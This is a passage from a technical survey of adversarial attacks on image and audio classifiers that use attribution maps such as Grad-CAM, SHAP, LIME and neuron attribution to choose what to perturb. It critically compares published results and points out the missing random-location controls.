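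Testing regions is more practical. An attacker who wants to place one fixed pattern on a 14-by-14 grid can try every cell with 196 queries and doesn't need a heatmap. Finding the best pair of cells for two such patterns takes 19,110 queries, and larger groups soon require too many queries to test every combination. The attacker could save effort by using a map to choose which combinations to try first, then querying the model to rule out those that don't work.

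## Attacks on image classifiers guided by attribution

Some attacks use an attribution map to choose which pixels to change. Others can change the whole image but use attribution scores as the loss, and try to shrink the evidence for the correct class. The evidence that maps help to choose pixels is weak, mostly because the studies don't compare the results with changes at random locations. Attribution scores work better as a loss, but only in transfer attacks, where the attacker can't compute the target network's gradients.

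### Choosing pixels by their sensitivity

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts a class $t$ that the attacker has chosen. For every pixel it computes how fast the output for $t$ rises as the pixel gets brighter, and how fast the outputs for all the other classes rise in total. In its simplest form, the score of pixel $i$ is

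$$s_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{k \neq t}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if the first slope is positive and the summed slope is negative, and zero otherwise. Here $F_k$ is the output for class $k$. The attack brightens the highest-scoring pixels, computes the slopes again and repeats.

Suppose brightening three pixels changes the target's output at rates of 2, 3 and 1, and the combined output of the other classes at rates of −2, 2 and −1. The scores are 4, 0 and 1. The second pixel raises the target's output fastest but scores zero, because brightening it would also raise the combined output of the other classes.

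In the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), "saliency" means sensitivity. The formula uses neither a pixel's current brightness nor a reference image, so a black pixel can get the highest score, which is impossible under LRP-0. JSMA also recomputes the scores as it changes the image, which keeps them up to date. Its success is evidence that an attacker can use gradients to choose pixels, but it isn't evidence for or against using Grad-CAM, LRP or DeepLIFT maps.

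Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) report in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* that JSMA had to change only about 4% of the input. We can't tell how much JSMA's scores helped without knowing how many randomly chosen pixels would have had the same effect. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) object in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* that the scores ignore how changes to different pixels interact, and that the attack works less well on colour images because it treats each colour channel separately.

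### Confining an attack to the marked region

A more direct test of a heatmap is to run an ordinary gradient attack but allow changes only where the map is high. This restriction can't reduce the $L_2$ norm of the smallest successful perturbation, because an unrestricted attack could find the same perturbation. It can only reduce the number of pixels changed, and how much it increases the $L_2$ norm depends on the region.

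The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how an attacker can pick a bad region by following a map. Its margin is $m = x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 2x_4$, which is 0.3 at $(0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$. LRP-0 gives the pixels contributions of 0.8, −1.5, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Smallest $L_2$ change that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.071 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$, which contribute most to the margin | 0.134 |
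| $x_2$ and $x_3$, which have two of the steepest slopes | 0.083 |
| A random pair, on average | 0.107 |

An attacker who followed the contributions would need a larger change than one who picked two pixels at random.

To study where attacks act, Xu and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs, each with a chosen target class, and divided the finished perturbations into patches of 13 by 13 pixels. Then they undid the changes in one patch at a time and measured the logits. Some patches had mainly suppressed the true class, others had mainly promoted the target class, and the rest had done both. In their examples, the suppressing patches matched the region that class activation mapping (CAM) marked for the true class in the original image. The promoting patches matched the region CAM marked for the target class in the altered image, which the attacker doesn't have at the start.

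Xu and colleagues then confined an attack to the top 30% of the CAM map for the true class. They show the effect on one image, a flatworm that the attack made the classifier label as a "knot". Confining the attack raised the largest local distortion from 0.25 to 1.2, and they explain that the unconfined attack had worked mainly by promoting "knot" in a different part of the image. The comparison was fair, since the unconfined attack was a strong gradient-based method that keeps its changes small. But a single image is weak evidence, and they didn't test a random region of the same size.

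They had more success choosing pixels another way. After a complete attack, they ranked the patches by how much each had moved the two logits, dropped the weakest and attacked again using only the rest. The table gives averages over 5,000 images for a ResNet with about 268,000 input values. IFGSM is FGSM repeated in small steps, and C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation. EAD and Str are variants of C&W that favour changing fewer values.

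| Attack | Values changed, before | Values changed, after | $L_2$, before | $L_2$, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 |
| C&W | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Str | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The second attack succeeded on every image with every method except IFGSM, which succeeded on 96.7% of images. C&W needed 92% fewer values for almost the same $L_2$ distortion. Where $L_2$ fell, the original attack can't have found the smallest perturbation.

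However, this ranking came from a successful attack rather than a heatmap of the original photograph. Like Rahnama and Tseng's PGD ranking, it shows that a gradient attack can find the sensitive places by itself. The comparison again lacks randomly chosen patches, so some of the saving may arise only because C&W spreads its changes more widely than it has to.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary perturbation's $L_2$ norm fell inside the top 30% of a map. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, so a moderately high score doesn't show that an attack concentrates on the marked region. The Str attack scored highest, although it uses no map, and IFGSM, which changes nearly every pixel, scored lowest. The scores were similar for CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE.

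### A smaller perturbation with CAMERAS

Jalwana and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. Their method, CAMERAS, refines Grad-CAM by feeding the network several enlarged copies of the image, which produce finer feature maps. It averages the activations and the gradients over the copies and multiplies the two averages cell by cell. They used the resulting map $M$, scaled from 0 to 1, to add a penalty to PGD:

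$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x + \delta,\, c_t) + \beta\,\lVert \delta \odot (1 - M)\rVert_2.$$

The target $c_t$ is the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty for changes is zero where the map is 1 and largest where it is 0. On the ImageNet validation photographs, this reduced the size of the perturbation for a ResNet-50 by 56.5% on average, while the network's confidence in the wrong class stayed at 99.99%.

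PGD is a strong attack but a poor baseline for comparing perturbation size, because its $L_\infty$ limit doesn't penalize changing more pixels. If PGD moved every pixel to the limit, leaving any four-fifths of them unchanged would reduce the $L_2$ length by 55%, whether those pixels were chosen by an attribution map or at random. A useful control would be the same penalty with a shuffled map, or with no map.

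An attack that minimises $L_2$ directly would be a stronger baseline. In the ResNet results of Xu and colleagues, C&W's perturbations were 73% shorter than IFGSM's, without a map. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the networks, targets and required confidence differ, but they show how much of the reduction could come from penalising size alone. The choice of baseline also explains the apparent conflict with the flatworm example: Jalwana and colleagues started from an attack that adds more distortion than it needs, while Xu and colleagues started from one that already kept distortion small.

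Jalwana and colleagues go further and propose adversarial perturbations as a sanity check for maps, arguing that both identify the most influential pixels. This is reasonable for a map of sensitivity, but a correct map of contributions could fail the check. It would fail in the earlier three-input model, where the input with the steepest slope contributed nothing.

### A patch away from the object

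An attack can succeed without altering the object that a heatmap marks. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) fooled Inception v3 with a patch of visible noise that covered about 2% of the image and no part of the main object. The noise also worked on other images and in other positions.

The patch adds evidence for another class, so it doesn't have to remove the evidence for the original one. Heatmaps are a poor guide to what to add, because they score what is already in the picture.

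LaVAN's budget differs from that of the confined attacks because it limits the area changed but not how much each pixel can change. As Xu and colleagues point out, such patches are much easier to see. The result means that a good location doesn't need a high attribution score, and that gradient optimisation can produce an effective pattern where a heatmap would be blank. It doesn't mean that the background is a better place to attack than the object.

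### SHAP values against FGSM

Mollard and colleagues make the most direct claim that attribution can guide an attack better than the gradient. Their attack computes a SHAP value for every pixel and colour channel. It then selects those that have large SHAP values and are close to black or white, and changes each in proportion to the size of its SHAP value. The table shows how often this attack and FGSM made the network give a wrong answer.

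| Images | Accuracy without attack | Errors with FGSM | Errors with SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 99.5% | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 98% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 34% | 60% |
| Faces of men and women | 97% | 69% | 98% |

The SHAP attack did better than FGSM on three of the four datasets, where the networks were small, but worse on cats and dogs, where the network was EfficientNet-B7, which has more than 66 million parameters.

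The attack is based on a pattern that Mollard and colleagues found in all four collections. Pixels of medium brightness had SHAP values near zero, and very dark or bright pixels had large ones. This probably follows largely from the method, though they treat it as a fact about well-trained classifiers. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average over reference images, so a pixel close to the average contributes little. The brightness at which SHAP values were near zero was about 0.4 for animal faces and 0.3 or less for the digits, which are mostly black and have a lower average.

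Moving a pixel towards the middle brightness therefore moves it towards the reference, which is the kind of change a contribution score describes. The move should lower the class's output if the pixel's score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. Mollard and colleagues write that the attack pushes pixels with positive scores towards the middle brightness and pixels with negative scores away from it. But their formula, as printed, uses only the size of the score, so it darkens every selected bright pixel and brightens every selected dark one. This would weaken the attack wherever the score is negative.

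The comparison with FGSM has larger problems. Mollard and colleagues matched the perturbation budgets by eye, adjusting each attack until the changes looked about equally faint. They report no $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distances that would put both attacks on one scale, and no test with other viewers. FGSM makes small changes across the whole image, while the attribution-guided attack makes larger changes in a few places, so a judgment by eye could easily favour either.

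FGSM was also unusually weak in these tests. On the three collections where it lost, its step was 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 51 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a simple digit classifier almost every time with a single visible step, but here FGSM succeeded only 34% of the time on digits. Mollard and colleagues blame uninformative gradients, probably correctly. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the loss is nearly flat, and its gradient can be too small for the computer to represent accurately, in which case FGSM follows the signs of rounding errors.

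The C&W attack avoids this problem without attribution by comparing logits, which keep a usable slope when the probabilities have flattened out. SHAP also explains the model's output and doesn't use the loss, so the SHAP-based attack's advantage may come from avoiding the flat loss rather than from the SHAP values themselves. Comparing it with C&W, or with an attack that uses the gradient of the logit, would separate the two explanations. Mollard and colleagues cite an iterative version of FGSM, but the formula they give takes a single step, so it's unclear how strong their gradient attack was.

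An easy control would be to move the same number of randomly chosen dark and bright pixels towards grey by the same amounts. Lowering the contrast of many pixels might confuse a small network, whichever pixels they are. The SHAP attack also needs a set of reference images and a lot of computation, while one step of FGSM needs a single backward pass.

### Malware and features that can't change slightly

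Malware classifiers often use features that are either present or absent in a program, so an attacker can only add or remove a feature completely. Contribution scores should therefore suit malware better than images. But the program also has to keep working, which usually makes adding a feature safer than removing one.

*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes how LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods, test features by setting them to 0. This can't show what adding a missing feature would do, so an attacker who can only add features would need a different reference, such as a harmless program that contains the missing features.

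Amich and Eshete applied the explanations after the attack. They took adversarial examples that had fooled malware and image classifiers and checked whether the changed features were the ones to which the explanation attributed the wrong answer. For the average model, the changed features were only weakly linked to those features in 45% of the adversarial examples. On average, 36% of the changed features supported the true class, so according to the explanation these changes had worked against the attack.

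They take this as a sign that success rates don't reveal when an attack is wasteful, and they use the direction of each feature's score to guide new attacks. The mismatch could also come from errors in the explanations. A change that works only in combination with others may get a score of the wrong sign, and LIME and SHAP can misjudge a model that isn't close to linear. Reversing the seemingly harmful changes one by one, as Xu and colleagues did with patches, would show which of them actually harmed the attack. The overlap figures alone don't show how an explanation-guided attack compares with random feature choices or a strong gradient attack.

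### Attacking the heatmap itself

In a transfer attack, PGD nearly always fools the surrogate (the attacker's own network), but it may exploit details that other networks don't share. If different networks rely on similar evidence, an attack that destroys this evidence should transfer better.

Chen and colleagues follow this idea in Attack on Attention. They observe that SGLRP heatmaps from VGG-19, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 look alike, although the architectures differ. Some LRP rules produce similar maps whatever the later layers contain, so this resemblance is weaker evidence than the attack's transfer rates.

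Their main loss compares two SGLRP maps, one for the correct class $c$ and one for the class $c'$ with the second-highest probability:

$$L_{\log}(x) = \log\lVert h(x, c)\rVert_1 - \log\lVert h(x, c')\rVert_1.$$

Here $h$ is the map and the double bars stand for the sum of its absolute scores. If the sums are 8 and 4, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the attack can lower it by reducing the first sum or increasing the second. Doubling every score leaves the loss unchanged, which is useful because the scale of the scores varies a lot between networks. The full attack adds the ordinary classification loss.

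Chen and colleagues also tried simpler losses. The table shows how often examples made on ResNet-50 fooled other networks.

| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | NASNet-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (PGD) | 67.8% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 28.4% |
| Sum of the correct class's scores | 66.8% | 57.2% | 43.9% | 33.0% |
| Difference between the two sums | 50.2% | 49.8% | 34.1% | 21.7% |
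| Ratio of the two sums ($L_{\log}$) | 74.9% | 64.2% | 50.1% | 36.3% |
| Ratio plus ordinary loss | 78.7% | 64.9% | 53.3% | 41.0% |

These comparisons are fairer than the one between SHAP and FGSM. Chen and colleagues tuned PGD and C&W for transfer and stopped every attack at the same average distortion, about 7 of 255 brightness steps, under a common $L_\infty$ limit. C&W did about as well as PGD, and the full attack did 11 to 15 percentage points better than PGD on the four networks in the table.

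The difference between the two sums did worse than PGD on all four, although it uses the same maps as the ratio. So attacking a heatmap doesn't help by itself, and the form of the loss matters a lot. Because these attacks can change every pixel, the right control would be a loss of the same form built from shuffled or random relevance scores, rather than random locations. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a loss.

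The choice of surrogate had a larger effect than the heatmap. In the same set of experiments, PGD on VGG-19 fooled Inception v3 in 71.8% of cases, while Attack on Attention on ResNet-50 fooled it in 52.2%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, Attack on Attention reached 79.8%. The heatmap gave no benefit on the surrogate itself, because PGD already succeeded there almost every time.

Chen and colleagues used VGG-19 to make DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial versions of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. All 13 ordinary networks they tested misclassified more than 85% of these images, and five adversarially trained networks misclassified more than 70%. To make the collection, they combined their loss with a technique that averages gradients over darker copies of the image. This technique also greatly improves PGD and C&W, so the error rates don't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

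### Attacking the most important neurons

Other transfer attacks score the neurons in a middle layer of the surrogate, then change the image to weaken the neurons that support the correct class and strengthen those that oppose it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways to weight the neurons.

- NRDM gives no weights and tries to change all the activations as much as possible.
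- FDA separates activations above and below the average, then suppresses the first group and strengthens the second, with equal importance within each.
- The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) weights each activation by its gradient, averaged over copies of the image with random parts missing.
- The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) uses a version of integrated gradients for neurons, with a black image as the reference.

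NAA's score for neuron $j$ is

$$A_j \approx (a_j - a_j^0)\,\bar g_j,$$

where $a_j$ is its activation on the image, $a_j^0$ its activation on the black image, and $\bar g_j$ the average gradient of the output with respect to the neuron along the line between the two. For example, a neuron that rises from 1 to 4 and has an average gradient of 2 gets a score of 6. The formula resembles HiResCAM's product of activation and gradient, with a reference and an averaged gradient added. It is an approximation that treats the layers before and after the neuron as unrelated, so the scores needn't add up exactly to the output. In exchange, it avoids nearly a million gradient computations at every step along the line.

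The next table gives success rates for adversarial examples made on Inception v3. MIM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction. All five attacks had the same $L_\infty$ limit of 16 brightness steps.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0% | 41.1% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
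| NRDM | 90.9% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 5.1% |
| FDA | 81.3% | 42.9% | 35.4% | 2.3% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 83.2% | 71.6% | 20.0% |
| NAA | 98.1% | 85.0% | 77.1% | 31.5% |

NRDM comes close to being the missing control because it attacks the features without weighting them by importance. Its lead over MIM on the two ordinary targets shows that attacking a middle layer helps even without attribution. FIA and NAA add another 20 to 26 points on these targets, so the weights evidently help too. But NRDM is an imperfect control because it pushes activations in any direction that increases the change. Shuffling NAA's scores among the neurons while keeping its loss would isolate the effect of the scores.

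Attribution gave no advantage with white-box access, where MIM succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking deep layers worked best on the surrogate, while middle layers worked best for transfer. Grad-CAM usually computes its heatmap at the last convolutional layer, which is therefore less suited to transfer attacks. In another test, NAA transferred best when it weighted positive and negative scores equally. An attack based on an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap would ignore the negative scores.

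NAA loses part of its lead over MIM when both attacks are strengthened. Zhang and colleagues combined every attack with two techniques, one that varies the input and one that spreads the changes over patches. With examples made on ResNet-152, NAA's lead on Inception v3 shrank from 32 points to 10 (92.0% against 81.8%). Its lead remained large on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet (52.8% against 18.1%), so its advantage over a good gradient attack was clearest on targets that were hard to fool.

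DANAA replaces the straight line from the black image with the path of an adversarial attack, to which it adds random noise. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *DANAA* that this raised success rates on adversarially trained networks by an average of 7.1 percentage points compared with NAA. For examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, the rate rose from 83.0% to 86.8%. They tested several amounts of noise but not a path without noise, so it isn't clear whether the curved path or the noise caused the improvement.

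The ranking of the older methods is less settled than either paper suggests. Both used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same $L_\infty$ limit, and both report how often FDA examples made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception v3. Zhang and colleagues report 83.9%, while Jin and colleagues report 15.7%. Their FIA results for the same pair of networks are much closer, at 83.0% and 80.7%. The 68-point gap for FDA probably reflects a difference in software or settings. It is many times larger than the improvements of a few points between FIA, NAA and DANAA on ordinary networks.

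## Attacks on audio classifiers guided by attribution

Attacks on audio classifiers also use importance scores to choose where to perturb the input. Studies of these attacks rarely compare the chosen places with random ones, a weakness they share with the image studies. An attacker can divide up a sound in more ways than a picture, and can perturb a stretch of time, a frequency band, a region of the spectrogram, or a single frequency throughout the recording.

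### Rewriting the music that Grad-CAM marks

*MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Grad-CAM to choose which parts of a piece of music to replace. The white-box version of the attack has four steps.

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap on the spectrogram and mark the highest-scoring regions.
2. Cut out these regions and let GACELA, a generative model for filling long gaps in music, produce a replacement that fits the surrounding sound.
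3. Adjust the replacement along the gradient to push the network away from the right answer, while keeping the sound close to the original.
4. Run GACELA again to smooth over the joins, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

The attacks targeted one network that recognises cover versions of songs and another that classifies music by genre. A hundred listeners rated how noticeable the changes were, from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceivable difference).

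| Attack | Success, cover songs | Success, genres | Rating, cover songs | Rating, genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.1% | 84.6% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| C&W | 88.5% | 89.1% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| MAIA | 92.8% | 93.5% | 4.0 | 3.8 |

MAIA succeeded more often than the other two attacks, and listeners noticed its changes less. However, the study compares a generator guided by Grad-CAM with noise that uses no map, and it has no control with randomly chosen segments, so the generator alone could explain the whole gain. Listeners may prefer a newly generated passage to added noise wherever it falls in the song, and a new passage can differ from the original far more than faint noise does. Running the generator on random segments, and PGD on the segments Grad-CAM marked, would separate the generator's effect from Grad-CAM's.

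The comparison attacks also look weak. Liu and colleagues limited every white-box method to ten iterations, although C&W usually needs many more. PGD with full access to an undefended network normally succeeds almost every time. The reported success rates and accuracies also seem inconsistent. If the attack made the genre network misclassify 93.5% of the recordings, the network's accuracy should have fallen to 6.5% or less, but the paper gives 46.6%. The two measures may come from different sets of recordings. MAIA leads on both, so the ranking of the attacks is more trustworthy than the percentages.

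Grad-CAM could still suit this attack better than one that adds faint noise, because replacing a passage removes the evidence in it.

The black-box version of MAIA finds its segments by silencing short pieces of the recording in turn, instead of using Grad-CAM. It measures how much each silence hurts the prediction, then splits the most important piece into smaller ones. With at most 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 80.1% of cover songs and 77.9% of genre recordings, compared with 74.9% and 72.4% for the better of two other black-box attacks. Silencing one piece at a time can miss redundant evidence, such as a repeated chorus. This version has no random-segment control either.

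### A mask learned together with the attack

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification*, trained a network to add noise that makes a system mistake one speaker for another. One part of the network produces noise $n$ and another produces a mask $m$, each as long as the recording. The perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,(n \odot m),$$

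where $\odot$ means multiplication sample by sample and $\varepsilon$ sets the overall loudness.

Yao and colleagues train the mask to be small and to make the attack succeed, so it shows where this attack puts its noise. They call it a saliency map, but they don't train it to match each sample's effect on the system. An attacker couldn't compute the mask beforehand and use it to plan the attack, as they could with a Grad-CAM heatmap.

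The table shows the results with and without the mask. In the closed-set task every speaker is known to the system, and in the open-set task the system can also reject a voice as unknown. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with that of the noise, so a higher value means quieter noise.

| Task | Mask | Success | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set | yes | 97.3% | 39.07 dB |
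| Closed set | no | 95.1% | 35.62 dB |
| Open set | yes | 98.0% | 39.2 dB |
| Open set | no | 96.7% | 37.1 dB |

In the closed-set task, the mask cut the noise power by more than half and slightly raised the success rate. This is better evidence than MAIA's because most of the attack was the same with and without the mask. But removing the mask also removes part of the network and the penalty that keeps the mask small. Shuffling the mask in time would test whether its location matters.

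A good gradient attack can be much quieter, even without a mask. In the open-set task, C&W succeeded 93.7% of the time at 64 dB, with about 300 times less noise power than Yao and colleagues needed, but in the closed-set task it succeeded only 52.9% of the time. The trained network's clearest advantage is speed. It takes 0.41 seconds per recording, compared with 9 to 130 seconds for C&W.

### Whether LIME finds the segments that flipped the label

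In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) attacked a network first and then checked whether they could use an explanation to find the changes responsible. They tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of randomly removing parts of the input, so their findings don't directly apply to Grad-CAM, LRP or DeepLIFT.

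Their network detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. A white-box attack perturbed each excerpt's waveform or spectrogram until the network's prediction changed. LIME then scored 20 blocks of the spectrogram to explain the new prediction. The researchers added only the part of the perturbation in the three highest-scoring blocks to the original excerpt and checked whether the prediction still changed.

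| Change of answer | Attack on the waveform | Attack on the spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| "No singing" to "singing" | 53% | 41% |
| "Singing" to "no singing" | 21% | 32% |

These rates don't prove that LIME chose the wrong blocks, because the attack had optimised all 20 blocks together and in some excerpts no three blocks may have been enough to change the answer. The researchers also tried the blocks where the perturbation was strongest. These changed the answer more often than LIME's blocks for almost every number of blocks, so better choices existed. Using every block with a positive LIME score changed the answer in 44% to 91% of cases, depending on the setting, while using the same number of blocks chosen by strength changed it in 55% to 99%.

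In a stricter test, the researchers used excerpts where altering a single block was enough to change the answer. LIME ranked this block first less than half the time, though this may still be much better than the 5% expected from random guessing. It also found conspicuous shapes that the researchers had drawn on spectrograms. LIME gives a score for how well its simple model fits the network, but this was only slightly higher when LIME had found the right block, so users couldn't use it to tell good explanations from bad ones.

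Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) found in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* that LIME located attacked regions of images better than plain gradients or Guided Backpropagation. This was partly why Praher and colleagues chose LIME. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) object in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* that compact regions favour LIME, which scores whole segments, over methods that spread their scores across many pixels.

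To make the comparison fairer, Hoedt and colleagues averaged the pixel scores within each segment. They tested 13 methods on five image networks, including integrated gradients, the closest of them to DeepLIFT. Adding the perturbation in the top three of about 11 segments changed the network's answer in 38% to 69% of images with LIME and in 22% to 52% with integrated gradients. Their audio experiments used only LIME.

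On images, all the methods did at least as well as choosing the most strongly perturbed segments, while on audio LIME did worse. The attacks may partly explain the difference. The image attack, PGD, tends to change most pixels by similar amounts, so the strength of the perturbation is a poor guide to which segment mattered. The audio attack penalised the total size of the change, which favours putting more of the perturbation where it has the most effect.

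These experiments applied LIME to the altered sound, so they test whether a method can diagnose a finished attack. An attacker has to decide what to perturb using the original sound, which may not yet contain the evidence for the new prediction.

### Changing a single frequency

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, present FreqReX, a tool that ranks the frequencies in a recording without access to the network's weights. It removes groups of frequencies, checks whether the network still gives the same label, and divides the groups that matter into smaller ones. Each frequency in the smallest set that is enough for the label gets a score of $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the set. Their attack changes the amplitude of the top-ranked frequency, then of the next ones as well, until the label changes.

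They report that changing one frequency out of about 240,000 altered the label in 58% of cases, and changing five altered it in 78%. Both figures are higher than the averages calculated from their results for individual networks. In the table, the first column of percentages gives the share of correctly classified recordings whose label changed with at most 1,000 altered frequencies. The last column is the product of the other two.

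| Network and task | Label changed | Share of these that needed one frequency | Changed by one frequency, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilHuBERT (first version), genre | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| DistilHuBERT (second version), genre | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| Wav2Vec2, genre | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Whisper, genre | 82% | 25% | 21% |
| AST, genre | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Wav2Vec2, emotion | 99% | 79% | 78% |
| DistilHuBERT, emotion | 75% | 35% | 26% |
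| Whisper, emotion | 99% | 9% | 9% |

Kelly and Chockler describe the 79% for Wav2Vec2 as a share of the successful attacks, and the other figures make sense only as shares of successes too. If so, one frequency was enough for about 31% of the recordings, averaged over the eight networks, and five were enough for about 43%. The 58% in the headline equals the share for the first version of DistilHuBERT alone.

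Changing a single frequency also changes nearly every sample, because each frequency is a steady wave that lasts for the whole recording. A 30-second recording with 16,000 samples per second has 480,000 samples and about 240,000 frequencies. The $L_0$ budget for changing one frequency is therefore 1 if the attacker counts frequencies and close to 480,000 if they count samples.

Kelly and Chockler treat the small number of altered frequencies as evidence that FreqReX finds the right ones. But the main paper reports no test that changes randomly chosen frequencies, or the loudest ones, by the same amount. Without this comparison, it is possible that the networks are sensitive to a steady tone at many frequencies, not only the ones FreqReX finds.

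In a second version of the attack, the researchers changed the frequencies only in short sections of the recording. This altered the label in 62% of cases, and they describe the changes as inaudible. But saving the sound as an ordinary WAV file, which rounds each sample to a whole number, often erased the changes. The attack is therefore most relevant to a service that accepts unrounded numbers directly.

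FreqReX's frequency sets resemble the exact explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues but give a weaker guarantee, because FreqReX tests them only with all other frequencies absent. An attacker might therefore succeed by adding sound at frequencies that FreqReX ranks low.

### Confining an attack to a band or a time span

An attribution map is of little use to an attacker unless some parts of the input are easier to attack than others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary*, using AudioSet, a collection of ten-second video clips labelled for 527 kinds of sound. They divided the mel-spectrogram into three groups of frequency bands and two halves in time, and confined an attack to each part. The table shows the network's mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, under two $L_2$ budgets.

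| Where the attack could act | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| Everywhere | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| Lowest 20 bands | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Middle 20 bands | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| Highest 24 bands | 0.266 | 0.121 |
| First half of the clip | 0.274 | 0.171 |
| Second half of the clip | 0.272 | 0.169 |

Attacks on the low bands did more damage than attacks on the high ones, while attacks on the two halves of the clip did almost equal damage. Li and colleagues write that attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget did similar damage across bands because this kind of attack was too powerful to show a difference. They give no figures for this, and they state in a footnote that the trend was the same for both kinds of budget. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that the choice of band is unimportant.

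Attacks confined to the low bands did more damage than attacks on all bands with the same $L_2$ budget. An unconfined attack can also perturb only the low bands, so its search must have missed the best perturbation. Some of the differences between bands may therefore come from how well the search worked in each.

The study also used a single perturbation for all clips. A dog may bark at the beginning of one clip and at the end of another, so the two halves should be about equally important on average, even if the classification of each clip depends on one moment. An attribution map made for each recording could still be useful, but the study didn't test this.

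Sometimes an attacker doesn't need an attribution map because the goal determines which part of the recording to perturb. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that report when each sound occurs. To hide the sound of a door opening during a particular three seconds, for example, their attack adds noise only during those seconds and penalises any change in the system's output for the rest of the recording.

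On one of the two systems, ATST-SED, their attack succeeded in 91.8% of cases at a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.55 dB. An older attack that also confined its noise to part of the recording succeeded in only 50.9% at the same ratio, so how each attack optimised its noise made a large difference. C&W, which could alter the whole recording, succeeded in 99.1%, but its noise was louder, at 9.32 dB.

### Audibility and relevance

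An attacker who wants to go unnoticed also has to consider where a person would hear the change. A loud sound masks noise that is close to it in frequency or follows soon after. Where noise is least audible depends on the recording and on human hearing, so it may differ from the regions most relevant to the network.

Suppose an attacker can add noise at one of three places in a song. The effect on the network is proportional to the amplitude of the noise.

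| Place | Loudest noise that stays hidden | Fall in the logit per unit of noise | Largest hidden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud chord | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Soft note | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Pause | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The pause is the worst place to add noise here because the attacker can hide so little there, even though a sensitivity map would rank it first. The chord would stop being the best place if noise there lowered the logit by only 0.2 per unit. Hidden noise in the chord could then lower the logit by at most 2, and the soft note would be better. The attacker needs the product of the logit's fall per unit of noise and the amount of noise that can be hidden, and neither an attribution map nor a model of hearing provides that alone.

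In one simplified case, a map does give the right order. Suppose noise stays hidden as long as it is below a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the amplitude $a$ in each spectrogram cell. If the gradient with respect to that amplitude is $g$, the largest hidden effect of a small change is

$$\rho\,|g|\,a.$$

This is proportional to the size of gradient times input, so LRP-0 on a ReLU network that takes amplitudes as input would rank the cells correctly. If the network takes log amplitudes instead, changing the amplitude by a fixed fraction shifts every cell's input by the same amount. The plain gradient then ranks the cells correctly, and multiplying it by the input would distort the ranking.

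A loud spectrogram cell can mask some noise in an empty cell next to it, but LRP-0 gives the empty cell a score of zero if the network takes amplitudes as input.

The parts of a recording that are most relevant to a classifier are sometimes also the parts that mask noise well. Yao and colleagues found that their mask concentrated the noise where the speech had the most energy, and they argue that this makes the noise less conspicuous. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio but not what people could hear. A burst of noise affects this ratio equally whether it falls under a loud vowel or in a pause, so two attacks with the same ratio can differ greatly in audibility. For the deepfake detector that relied on silence, however, the relevant passages mask noise poorly because they contain little sound.

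### LRP and DeepLIFT as guides

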